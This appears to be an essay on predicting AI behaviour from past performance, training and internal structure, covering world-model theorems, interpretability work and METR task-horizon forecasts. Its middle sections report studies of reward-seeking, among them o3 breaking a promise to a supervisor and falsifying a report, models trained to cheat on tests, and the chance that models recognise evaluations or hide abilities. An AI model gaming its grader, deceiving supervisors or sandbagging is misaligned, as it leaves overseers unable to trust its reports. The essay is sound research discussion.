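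Conant and Ashby (1970) had earlier made a similar claim without these conditions, in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. A regulator keeps a system under control, as a thermostat does. The paper claimed that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system, and concluded that making a model is necessary. It has over 1,700 citations, according to *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, but people dispute whether it proves what its title claims. John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, considers its title and summary extremely misleading.

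As Richens and colleagues explain, Conant and Ashby show only that, under strong assumptions, the regulator always responds to the same state in the same way. Conant and Ashby count this fixed response as a model, but it could be the same in every state. If a greenhouse stays at the right temperature with its vents open, a piece of wood that props them open is a perfect regulator, yet it contains no useful information about how the temperature changes. The bets about the door rule out such cases, because a robot that always turned on the green light would do terribly when *k* was low.

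### An experiment with an unreliable agent

Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. They then used the agents' choices between simple bets to estimate the environment's transition probabilities.

At every level of experience and every goal depth, the agents failed completely at some goals that the best policy could achieve. Their worst-case failure rate was therefore 1, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The recovered models were still fairly accurate. With the deepest goals, the average error was 0.155 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.031 for those with 10,000. The error also fell as the agents became able to handle deeper goals with a low average failure rate, at about the pace the theorem predicts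 for agents that meet its conditions.

The result is less surprising than it sounds, because each agent built an explicit model from its experience and used it to plan. The recovery method had no access to that model, so the experiment shows that a model an agent already has can be recovered from its choices, but not that agents built without a model develop one.

Nayebi (2026) later proved a similar theorem in *What Capable Agents Must Know* for agents that do well on average over a set of bets, even if they fail completely on a few of them. The average error of the recovered model shrinks as the goals get deeper and the agent's average shortfall gets smaller.

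We also can't expect perfectly even competence. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that no imperfect agent whose choices depend only on the current state and the goal can stay within any fixed failure rate below 1 as goals get deeper without limit. Small shortfalls can multiply. For example, an agent that is 99% as successful as the best policy at a sub-goal it must repeat 500 times is less than 1% as successful overall. We therefore can't assume that such an agent's world model becomes exact at unlimited depth.

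Lu and colleagues instead certify individual transitions, using bets that depend only on one transition probability. In a maze with 625 states, they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route, but often got stuck in loops when it had to fetch the pen and write. Lu and colleagues thus used a piecemeal world model to successfully predict performance on new tasks. But certification requires the true transition probability or a good estimate of it, so testers need a simulator or plenty of data. For uncertified transitions, Lu and colleagues could not tell whether the agent had a bad model or planned badly with a good one.

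### New goals and new environments

The warehouse robot faces new goals in an environment that stays the same. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, had already studied agents that keep the same goal while the environment changes. They prove that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if it adapts well enough to a large set of distribution shifts. These shifts are interventions, which change a variable from outside. The agent is told what has changed but cannot practise under the new conditions.

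In one of their examples, a doctor moves to a ward where patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. To make good decisions there, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. The proof again uses the point at which a decision switches. Suppose a perfect doctor isolates patients whenever the chance of infection is above 20%, and half of untreated patients are infected. If the doctor stops isolating patients once 75% of the ward has received a drug, the infection rate *x* among treated patients must satisfy 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75*x* = 0.2, so *x* is 10%. We can therefore infer from the doctor's decisions that the drug lowers the infection rate from 50% to 10%.

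Richens and Everitt show that the recovered model is exact for perfect agents in almost all environments, and that its errors grow as the agent performs worse. Weak causal links may be impossible to recover from an imperfect agent. Their proof requires the agent to cope with interventions on every relevant variable, and it covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, such as a diagnosis. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

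Adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment. A robot might be able to turn on the heating but not touch the thermometer. It knows that turning on the heating warms the room and raises the reading. This is enough to plan for any combination of temperature and reading, even if the robot doesn't know which causes the other. But if someone holds a match to the thermometer, the robot needs to know that a high reading does not heat the room. Good performance on many goals is therefore weak evidence that an agent will cope when its surroundings change, even if its transition model is perfect.

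Knowing how likely each action is to lead to each outcome doesn't always tell us what would have happened under a different action. Suppose two drugs each cure half of all patients. The transition probabilities are the same whether the drugs cure the same half or opposite halves, so they don't determine whether a patient who died after taking one drug would have survived with the other. Nayebi proves that we generally cannot infer such counterfactuals from an agent's choices on these bets.

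### Random choices and hidden states

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random and sees everything relevant. Cifuentes removes both assumptions, but the result covers agents that choose at random only if their failure rate is below 0.5. An agent that flips a coin to choose between the green and red lights succeeds half the time on every bet. Failure rate is measured against the best policy, which can't succeed more than 100% of the time, so the coin-flipper's failure rate is never above 0.5, even though we can't learn anything about the door from its choices.

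In the extension to hidden states, an agent can meet the conditions even if every state looks the same to it, as long as its goals refer to the true states. It can wander at random until it has pushed the door ten times, without knowing where it is. Only its first choice, between green and red, depends on how often the door opens. Cifuentes points out that this agent can achieve a goal without realizing it. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it might not need to know the true probabilities. How much it would need to know is still an open question.

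Nayebi instead asks what an agent must remember. Suppose a robot has to bet on whether a closed door will open. The door has a 10% chance of opening if the robot saw someone lock it, and a 90% chance otherwise. A robot whose memory does not distinguish these two histories has to bet the same way after both. If both are equally common, it wins half its bets, while a robot that remembers wins 90%. An agent can therefore keep its average losses low only if its memory distinguishes the two histories. But Nayebi stresses that the tasks force an agent to keep only the distinctions they test, so the robot can forget whether someone locked the door if no bet depends on it.

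### What the theorem does not show

When Richens and colleagues say that an agent contains a world model, they mean that its policy encodes one, so someone who knows what the agent would choose for each goal can calculate the transition probabilities. They state that this does not show that the agent uses a model to plan. Block imagined a machine that looks up a stored reply to every possible conversation. A similar table could list the best action for every goal and history. An agent using this table would fully satisfy the theorem, and the transition probabilities could be calculated from the table's entries, but the agent would never predict what happens when it pushes a door. The structural position is about internal organization, and the theorem allows any organization that produces the right choices.

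The theorem also doesn't show that researchers could read the world model from a neural network's activity. That activity determines the network's choices, so it must contain the information in some form, but a probe may not be able to detect it. Questioning the agent avoids this problem but requires many bets. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome, and each needs its own series of bets. The maze with 625 states has almost two million combinations.

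Language models are even further from the theorem's setting. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the theorem in support of developing world models for language-model agents. Developing them may be a good idea, but the theorem does not establish that existing language models contain accurate world models. An agent that works on the web sees only part of each site's state, the sites change over time, and after sending an email it can't return to the earlier state. Cifuentes and Nayebi deal with some of these difficulties under assumptions of their own. Researchers would also have to show that the agent is competent at the right set of goals, which high scores on ordinary benchmarks do not show.

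### Which position the theorem supports

These results give the structural position some support because, within the theorem's conditions, an agent can't be competent at many deep goals without information about how the environment works. Competence at a limited set of bets also implies a model that could, in principle, help plan for any goal in the same environment. Someone worried about misuse should therefore expect a broadly competent agent to contain knowledge that it has never used for a harmful task. Whether it could carry out such a task would still depend on how well it plans.

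Richens and Everitt go further and write that "There is no robust control without 'understanding'", by which they mean learning a causal model. Under that definition, robust performance implies understanding. But a forecaster who has established robust performance already knows that the agent will come within a factor of 1 − δ of the best policy on every goal covered. Learning that the agent has a world model does not change that forecast.

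To use the structural position for forecasting, we need to infer in the other direction, from what an agent contains to how it will perform on untested goals. The theorem supports one such inference, about failure. Suppose an agent's choices imply a probability of 0.7 for an outcome whose true probability is 0.5. This error of 0.2 is within the bound at depth 51 only if δ is at least 0.75, so the agent must be at most a quarter as successful as the best policy on some goal of depth 51 or less.

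A forecaster can sometimes apply the same reasoning before testing the agent. If nothing in a robot's training bears on how often a certain door opens, its choices can match the true probability only by luck. The forecaster should expect it to do badly on some long tasks that depend on that door. Making this forecast requires knowing what the robot could have learned, but not deciding whether it understands doors.

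## Predicting behaviour from training and internal structure

Knowing what a robot had a chance to learn, or how it works inside, can give a forecaster information that the robot's past behaviour does not. In practice, the two positions disagree about whether someone with this extra knowledge predicts new behaviour better than someone who has seen only past behaviour.

To compare two such forecasters fairly, we must fix their predictions in advance, because many failures look predictable afterwards to anyone who knows how a model works. The forecaster who sees only behaviour also needs a good method, such as ADeLe's demand ratings, because a forecaster who assumes that old scores will carry over is too easy to beat. The test conditions must also be new to both. For example, the transformer trained on orbits predicted positions almost perfectly, and its limits appeared only when researchers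 had it predict forces.

### Failures predicted from next-word training

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) predicts language models' behaviour from how developers train them, without examining their internals. The idea comes from biology. We would expect birds that store seeds and come back for them months later to have good spatial memory. Clark's nutcrackers, which store thousands of seeds a year, do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which rely much less on stored seeds.

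Language models are trained to predict the next token of internet text. McCoy and colleagues therefore expected them to be more accurate when the task is common in such text, when the correct answer is likely text, and when the input is likely text. They expected this even for tasks with a fixed procedure, where likelihood should make no difference.

One such task is a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times as common on the internet as a shift of 12, but no easier to decode. In one example with a shift of 13, GPT-4 correctly produced "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the same sentence had a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The pattern held across several tasks:

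| GPT-4's task | What varied | Accuracy when common or likely | Accuracy when rare or unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a cipher | Correct answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a sequence of words | Correct answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Version of the task | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding with a shift of 13 | Input | 21% | 11% |

Bayes' rule suggests why a likely answer helps. If *c* is the coded text, the odds between the right sentence and a wrong one are

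P(right | *c*)/P(wrong | *c*) = [P(*c* | right)/P(*c* | wrong)] × [P(right)/P(wrong)]

A perfect decoder rules out the wrong sentence because it could not have produced *c*, so it doesn't matter how common each sentence is in ordinary text. An unreliable decoder might calculate only that *c* fits the right sentence ten times as well as the wrong one. If the wrong sentence is also 100 times as common, the decoder will rate it ten times as likely as the right one.

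Someone who expected GPT-4 to score 51% on unlikely sentences too would have overestimated its score by 38 points. McCoy and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that would produce mistakes, and they did not compare their predictions with those of a forecaster who had studied GPT-4's errors on similar tasks and might have noticed the same pattern. Their success is good evidence that knowing how a model was trained helps researchers decide where to look for failures, but weaker evidence that it helps more than carefully studying the model's behaviour.

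The scores are out of date, since a reasoning model can work through a cipher one letter at a time, which leaves less room for guessing a plausible sentence. McCoy and colleagues also left out everything developers do to a model after next-word training, because that stage was then comparatively short. Developers have since greatly expanded *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which a model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and the developers adjust the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Forecasters using the same approach today also have to ask what behaviour RL favours.

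### Internal signs of a wrong answer

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answers would be correct on tasks that involved manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. They looked for *causal variables*, pieces of information inside the model that help determine its answer.

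Suppose a model works out what language people speak in a city by first identifying the country. The country is then a causal variable. Huang and colleagues' first method, *counterfactual simulation*, checks whether the model has formed this variable for a particular question. If it has, replacing the internal activity that represents France with the activity that represents Japan should change the answer from French to Japanese. Their second method, *value probing*, reads the variable's value from the activity and uses it to predict whether the answer will be right.

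Both methods had a high AUROC on familiar kinds of questions. On out-of-distribution questions, they beat methods that used internal features regardless of whether those features caused the answer. This is close to the result required to support the structural position, that information about organization predicts better than a signal that merely correlates with success. A plausible explanation is that a correlation can disappear when the questions change, as it did with BERT's cue words, while a cause of the answer stays informative as long as the model keeps using the same mechanism.

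Researchers must find the mechanism before using either method, and both methods work only on questions the model is already processing. This makes them well suited to warning a user that an answer is probably wrong. A company deciding whether to release a model needs predictions about millions of questions nobody has asked yet, and it could use these methods on only a sample of them.

Internal evidence can also explain why a model fails. In *Circuits Updates* (2025), Goel, Gurnee and colleagues report preliminary work on 129 two-choice questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. When they added a statement suggesting that the user would use the answer to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give. They traced the drop to an interaction between internal features associated with harm and with refusal, which kept parts of the model from attending to the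 correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%, so the model still had the information it needed.

A forecaster could have reached the last conclusion with less work from behaviour alone, by asking the same questions without the harmful statement. The internal analysis also showed how the failure came about. That could help predict how the model handles other requests that activate the same feature, but Goel and colleagues used it to explain a drop they had already seen.

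### Two motives behind the same behaviour

Comparing answers with and without a harmful statement works because the two versions produce different behaviour. When a system behaves correctly throughout training, however, its behaviour may not show why. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions an agent that was rewarded in a game for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Watching it play more levels like these could not have shown which of the two it had learned, but someone who knew that the coin never moved could have thought of moving it.

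In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) look for general rules that would predict such mistakes from an agent's training. They studied over 100 sequences of training tasks and more than 250 environments unlike those in training, and found that salient features were one of the influences on the agents' behaviour in these new environments.

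Language models may learn to pursue a good grade, just as the agent learned to run right. If the grader always rewards what the developers intend, a model that aims for the grade will behave the same as one that aims to do what the developers intend. Højmark and colleagues define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. In one of their examples, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

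To separate the two aims, Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed about its grader. They trained the model further on thousands of invented news articles, memos, papers and other documents, all written as if the grader had a particular preference. They did not just state this false preference in the prompt, because a capable model may not believe it, or may recognize a test and do what the testers seem to want. The documents never showed AI models acting on the preference, since the model might then have imitated them.

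Changing one of a model's beliefs turned out to be an ambiguous test of its motives. Suppose a model starts using list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, after learning that its grader likes them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. In early experiments, a model that Højmark and colleagues had trained to please OpenAI's leadership made this kind of inference. It learned that EU law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must agree, and started writing them.

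Højmark and colleagues solved this by setting the grader against another party. They made two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and that users prefer for-loops, a longer way of doing the same thing. The other learned the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when users prefer them

If the rates of comprehensions in the two copies are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows users would have a negative gap. A model with a general tendency to write comprehensions would write many of them in both copies, so its gap would be close to zero.

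Højmark and colleagues repeated this with two other style choices, one between single and double quotation marks and one between two ways of handling errors. Besides users, they set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law, which served as a control. They also converted the rates to log-odds before averaging, because a rate already near 100% has little room to rise. On that scale, going from 98% to 99% counts about as much as going from 50% to 67%, since both double the odds.

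### Checking the measure and applying it to o3

Nobody knows in advance what an ordinary model aims at, so Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. In the version trained to please the grader, the grader's lead over users was 81 points.

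The method did less well with the version trained to please users. On three other sets of tasks, it leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this more to the version than to the method, since the original model already favoured the grader and this training had taken hold least firmly. That explanation is plausible, because the training did move the gap towards users. But they proposed it after seeing the result, and it means the method can miss an aim that a model has only partly learned.

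They had more success with two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on tests. On comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood itself judged that Kimi K2.5 had learned to cheat less strongly.

Højmark and colleagues then examined four versions of o3, saved at successive points in an RL run meant to improve its abilities, with no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each version, covering every style feature, pair of parties and direction of preference, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as RL continued. Gaps between the other parties changed much less, so a general improvement in learning from documents about preferences doesn't fully explain the increase. The size of the increase varied with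 the tasks, and the evidence was mixed on two of the four main sets.

A preference for quotation marks is harmless, so they ran a similar experiment on honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it cannot finish without it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. These are the shares of attempts in which each copy broke its promise:

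| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The same pattern appeared when the model had to decide whether to falsify a regulatory report. The 87% is close to how often the late version broke its promise before reading any of the documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour. Both sets of documents made the early version break its promise much less often, probably because both discuss honesty at length. The difference between the copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

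Judged by ordinary test scores alone, a late version that believes the grader rewards honesty would look fairly trustworthy, since it would keep its promise 91% of the time. A forecaster who knows about the 78-point difference would expect that honesty to depend on what the model believes about its grader, and would not count on it where grading is absent or flawed.

The results apply to coding and closely related tasks, on unreleased versions of a 2025 OpenAI model, and they may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the study on versions of Olmo 3 from before and after RL, in which the effect did not appear. Either RL does not always increase reward-seeking or the method failed to detect it in Olmo, and we cannot tell which from the null result alone.

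Even a large gap does not show why a model follows the grader. The model may value approval for its own sake, or seek it to avoid being modified and so protect some other aim. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both motives, but they could lead to very different behaviour once nobody is grading. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. Each motive would need its own test, in a situation where it leads to different behaviour from the others.

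### Which traits spread during training

The study of o3 measured reward-seeking after RL had produced it, but developers would rather know before a training run which traits it will make more common. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood introduce *trait selection decomposition*, a mathematical framework that measures the training pressures behind such changes. They want to replace qualitative arguments about these pressures with quantities that people can compare and test.

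*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) takes a related approach with the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to track how selection changes a trait. Here is a simple version for training. Let *p* be the share of a model's responses that have some trait, such as mentioning the grader. Let *r*₁ be the average reward of responses with the trait, *r*₀ the average of those without it, and *r* the overall average. If training makes each response more or less common in proportion to its reward, then

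change in *p* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*r*₁ − *r*₀)/*r*

If 20% of responses mention the grader and score an average of 0.7, while the others average 0.5, the overall average is 0.54. The share of responses that mention the grader then increases by 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2/0.54, or about 0.06, to 26%. A trait that never appears has *p* = 0, so it cannot spread, however high it would score.

Training can spread a trait that does not itself earn reward. If careful responses are rewarded and also mention the grader more often, both habits will spread. *Trait Hitchhiking* demonstrates this in a simulation where reward depends on the quality of an action and a separate trait is correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, and the Price equation matched these changes very closely.

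The equation describes how a trait changes given its current relation to reward, but that relation can change during training. To forecast the end of a long run, developers would have to know how the relation will develop or measure it again along the way.

Van der Weij and colleagues predict that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training should favour strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. Some invented numbers illustrate the reasoning. Suppose a trick that works on only one kind of task starts with 1,000 times the weight of reward-seeking, and each round of training multiplies the weight of any strategy that works on the current task by 1.1. After 100 rounds on that kind of task, both strategies have grown by the same factor, so the trick still has 1,000 times the weight.

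If those 100 rounds are spread over 20 kinds of task, each with its own trick, each trick helps in only five rounds and its weight grows by a factor of 1.6. Reward-seeking helps in all 100, so its weight grows by a factor of nearly 14,000, and it ends up about nine times as common as any one trick. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a different toy model. In that model, reward-seeking comes to dominate if the tasks are varied enough, however rare it is at the start, and the variety required follows roughly a power law.

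Developers usually fix a shortcut by varying the training, for example by putting the coin in different places. If the prediction is right, this removes the narrow tricks and strengthens reward-seeking. But doing what the developers intend also works across environments, and it gains just as much from variety wherever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Which strategy spreads more should depend on how common each is at the start and how often the grader makes mistakes that a reward-seeker can exploit. The toy calculation also ignores the time a model spends thinking about the grader, which it could spend on the task.

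These predictions come from knowledge of training. Developers can test them by running the same amount of RL on a narrow set of tasks and on a varied set, then measuring the grader gap after each. They don't need to look inside the model or decide whether it understands what a grader is.

### What internal tools can do so far

Researchers may still need to look inside a model when its answers and written reasoning reveal less about how it reached a decision. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this as one reason why Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of Claude models, changed its priorities. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The team's long-term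 aim had been to explain models completely, by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety within 18 months.

A complete account of a model has proved hard to produce. Anthropic's team has had more success with tools that turn internal activity into readable text. The company already uses monitors based on these tools, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, giving up ambitious reverse-engineering for problems where it could measure progress, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

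Partial tools can still detect things that a model's words do not reveal. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's findings on two Claude models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, probes could distinguish environments that were easier to exploit for reward from those that were harder. When researchers altered the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation was influencing its behaviour. But a model might notice a grader and ignore it, so awareness of a grader is not the same as reward-seeking.

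The change of priorities counts against the most ambitious version of the structural position, in which forecasters would predict behaviour from a full description of a model's organization. It counts much less against a modest version, because researchers can look for a particular piece of internal structure, such as a representation of the grader, without having explained the rest of the model.

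### Why METR judged Anthropic's risk to be low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows how much each kind of evidence contributes to an actual forecast. The report considers whether *misalignment*, meaning tendencies that conflict with what developers intend, could make Anthropic's models cause a catastrophe. Anthropic argues in part that the models are very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that it has failed to notice. As evidence, it cites its experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to produce misalignment, a review of how it trained the current models, and an assessment of their alignment.

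The strength of this argument depends on whether a misaligned model would have looked different. Suppose someone initially thinks a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden aim. If the model would pass an assessment 90% of the time with such an aim and 95% without one, passing lowers the probability only to 9.5%. If it would pass just 30% of the time with the hidden aim, passing lowers the probability to 3.4%. A reward-seeking model that knows it is being assessed resembles the first case, and experience with earlier models adds little if they could have passed for the same reason. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the report that its models may recognize evaluations more often than it thinks.

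METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such a catastrophe. They put less weight on safeguards and alignment training, thought the report was far from confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or blocked its publication, but did neither.

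This judgment gives some support to the prediction-only position. If a model cannot do something, forecasters can predict that it won't, whatever it understands or aims at. But such forecasts stop working as models improve, and the difference between a model with good aims and one whose only aim is a good grade then begins to matter. The forecasts also rely on tests of what a model can do, and a model with a hidden aim might have a reason to do badly on those tests. Anthropic's argument therefore includes a separate claim that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities.

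### More evidence, or evidence about structure

A defender of the prediction-only position can accept all these results by treating training records and internal activity as more evidence. In the earlier notation, both belong in *E*, and the forecast is still P(behaviour | *E*). The grader gap fits this description particularly well. Højmark and colleagues changed a model's training and compared what two copies did, so they defined and measured reward-seeking through behaviour. They also treat it as a matter of degree that may vary by type of task, and they don't judge the model overall.

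Evidence about a model's training or internal structure is useful for prediction only once someone has a hypothesis about what that evidence represents. Huang and colleagues got better predictions out of distribution by choosing the features that played a causal role in the answer. Højmark and colleagues had to suppose that a model might represent its grader separately from its users and developers before they could design their experiment. Their method works only if models have such a representation and the invented documents change it.

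Both sides have a point, but the internal structures that helped predict behaviour are much narrower than understanding, such as a variable that a particular task requires or a belief about a particular grader. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes training an AI system on a large collection of experiments about another model. The system would turn a narrow question, such as whether that model has an aim it would not disclose, into a criterion that people can test, and then produce the data to test it. This plan has not yet been carried out.

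A forecasting contest could test how much these narrow structures help predict behaviour. It would use several models that score equally well on honesty tests. One forecaster would see all the models' past answers, a second would also see each model's grader gap, and a third would see all of this plus readings from an internal probe for the grader. All three would predict how often each model will break a promise in a new kind of task with no sign of a grader. The differences between their Brier scores would measure how much the extra information improved the predictions.

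## Forecasting systems that do not yet exist

The contest would use models that already exist, but governments drafting laws and companies planning safeguards also need to know what models will do in a year or two. Nobody can question, probe or retrain a model that has not been built, so forecasters have to use evidence from other systems and assume that something carries over, such as a rate of improvement or a limit on what models can learn from text.

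Future systems are a harder case for the prediction-only position than existing ones. Testers who can sample a system's answers need little theory to estimate how it will answer similar questions. But a future system is out-of-distribution for every method fitted to present ones, so the forecaster needs some reason to expect the pattern seen in present systems to continue. A verdict on whether models understand could supply that reason. If models don't understand language and a task requires understanding, then later models of the same kind should fail at it too. People have been making forecasts like this for years, and we can now check some of them.

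### Verdicts used as forecasts

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Bender and Koller, who imagined the octopus on the undersea cable, argued that a system cannot learn meaning from the form of language alone. To support this, they gave GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, the question about the bear and the sticks and asked it to complete "Three plus five equals". It failed at both, and they argued that no pure language model could do the sum.

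That was an unusually specific prediction, and it was wrong. In OpenAI's 2020 tests, GPT-3, a model trained only to predict text, got every two-digit addition right when the prompt included a few worked examples. Today's chatbots also give sensible advice about bears.

Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, still calls language models "synthetic media generating machines". Gebru and Bender (2026), in *主張：「超知能」近づく？*, an opinion piece in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, dismiss last summer's results in hacking and mathematics. They argue that the hacks mostly exposed poor security and that the mathematics was less original than it looked. Even if they are right, the debate has moved from three plus five, the example used in 2020, to how original a model's mathematics is.

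The computer scientist Yann LeCun gave a similar example in a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. LeCun thought that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. By 2023, OpenAI's chatbots were answering the question correctly. The interview had put the answer into text by then, so a fair test would use new versions, such as a cup on a tray on a trolley. LeCun claimed that text could not teach such things at all, so a model trained only on text would refute him if it handled many new versions.

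Later in 2022, Browning and LeCun argued more broadly in *AI and the limits of language* that most human knowledge, like all animal knowledge, never takes the form of words, so models trained on language alone are "doomed to a shallow understanding". They added that such a system would never approximate human intelligence, however long it trained. This claim is much harder to check than the table example because it specifies neither a date nor a task. It also covers only systems trained on language alone, so a defender can exclude any model that has also learned from images or from trial and error.

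LeCun and Browning both still hold that AI models do not understand. In *AI for the Real World*, Gamble quotes LeCun as saying that models succeed in two domains, presumably programming and mathematics, because reasoning there mostly consists of manipulating symbols. He says they are "just never going to get there" on everyday tasks that need common sense and planning. Browning told The AITEC Podcast that models still lack genuine comprehension, noting that they have trouble with negation and with intuitive physics, for example by proposing to inflate a couch.

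People who judged that AI understands have also expected too much of it. Mitchell and Krakauer quote a researcher who was convinced by LaMDA, a Google chatbot, that such systems "in a very real sense understand a wide range of concepts", partly because it gave humanlike answers about what other people believe. Anyone who inferred from this that the ability was robust would have been surprised when GPT-3.5, a later model, answered wrongly because the popcorn bag was transparent. Others adopted the slogan "Scale is all you need", expecting larger networks and more text, perhaps with images, to produce human-level understanding. The slogan set no deadline, so it can't strictly be proved wrong, but developers did not rely on scale alone, and much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics came from reinforcement learning.

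All these forecasts also assumed that a particular task requires understanding. When a model then did the task, its critics could give up either that assumption or their verdict that the model didn't understand, and they usually gave up the assumption. A verdict that people keep whatever the result can't be used to predict the next result. The specific claims about sums and tables were wrong, but they were more useful because everyone could see that they were wrong.

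### The length of tasks

METR's forecasts do not depend on any verdict. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it measures how difficult a task is by how long a skilled person takes to do it. Most tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. AI agents attempt each task six times, and METR fits a falling curve to each agent's successes. The curve can be written as

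P(success) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the time a person needs and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* = *h*, the probability is 50%, so *h* is called the *50% time horizon*. It is a measure of difficulty and not of how long the agent works.

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) puts its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. These figures make β about 0.8, so the curve gives GPT-5 just over a one in four chance of completing an eight-hour task. But length explains only part of a task's difficulty. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third and never completed another third.

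To forecast, METR plots the best horizon against release dates. If it doubles every *d* months, then after *m* months

*h* = *h*₀ × 2^(*m*/*d*)

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put the horizon's doubling time, *d*, at about 7 months, or growth of 3.3 times a year. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), was published on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year.

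In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra used the trend to forecast the best 50% horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance to more than about 40 hours, roughly a work week. The best model at the time had a horizon of about 5 hours. Within weeks METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and in March Cotra (2026) guessed in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the horizon would be above 100 hours by the end of the year. METR has changed its tasks since, so the comparison is rough. Still, the trend gave her a reasonable forecast, and her main error was choosing too long a doubling time.

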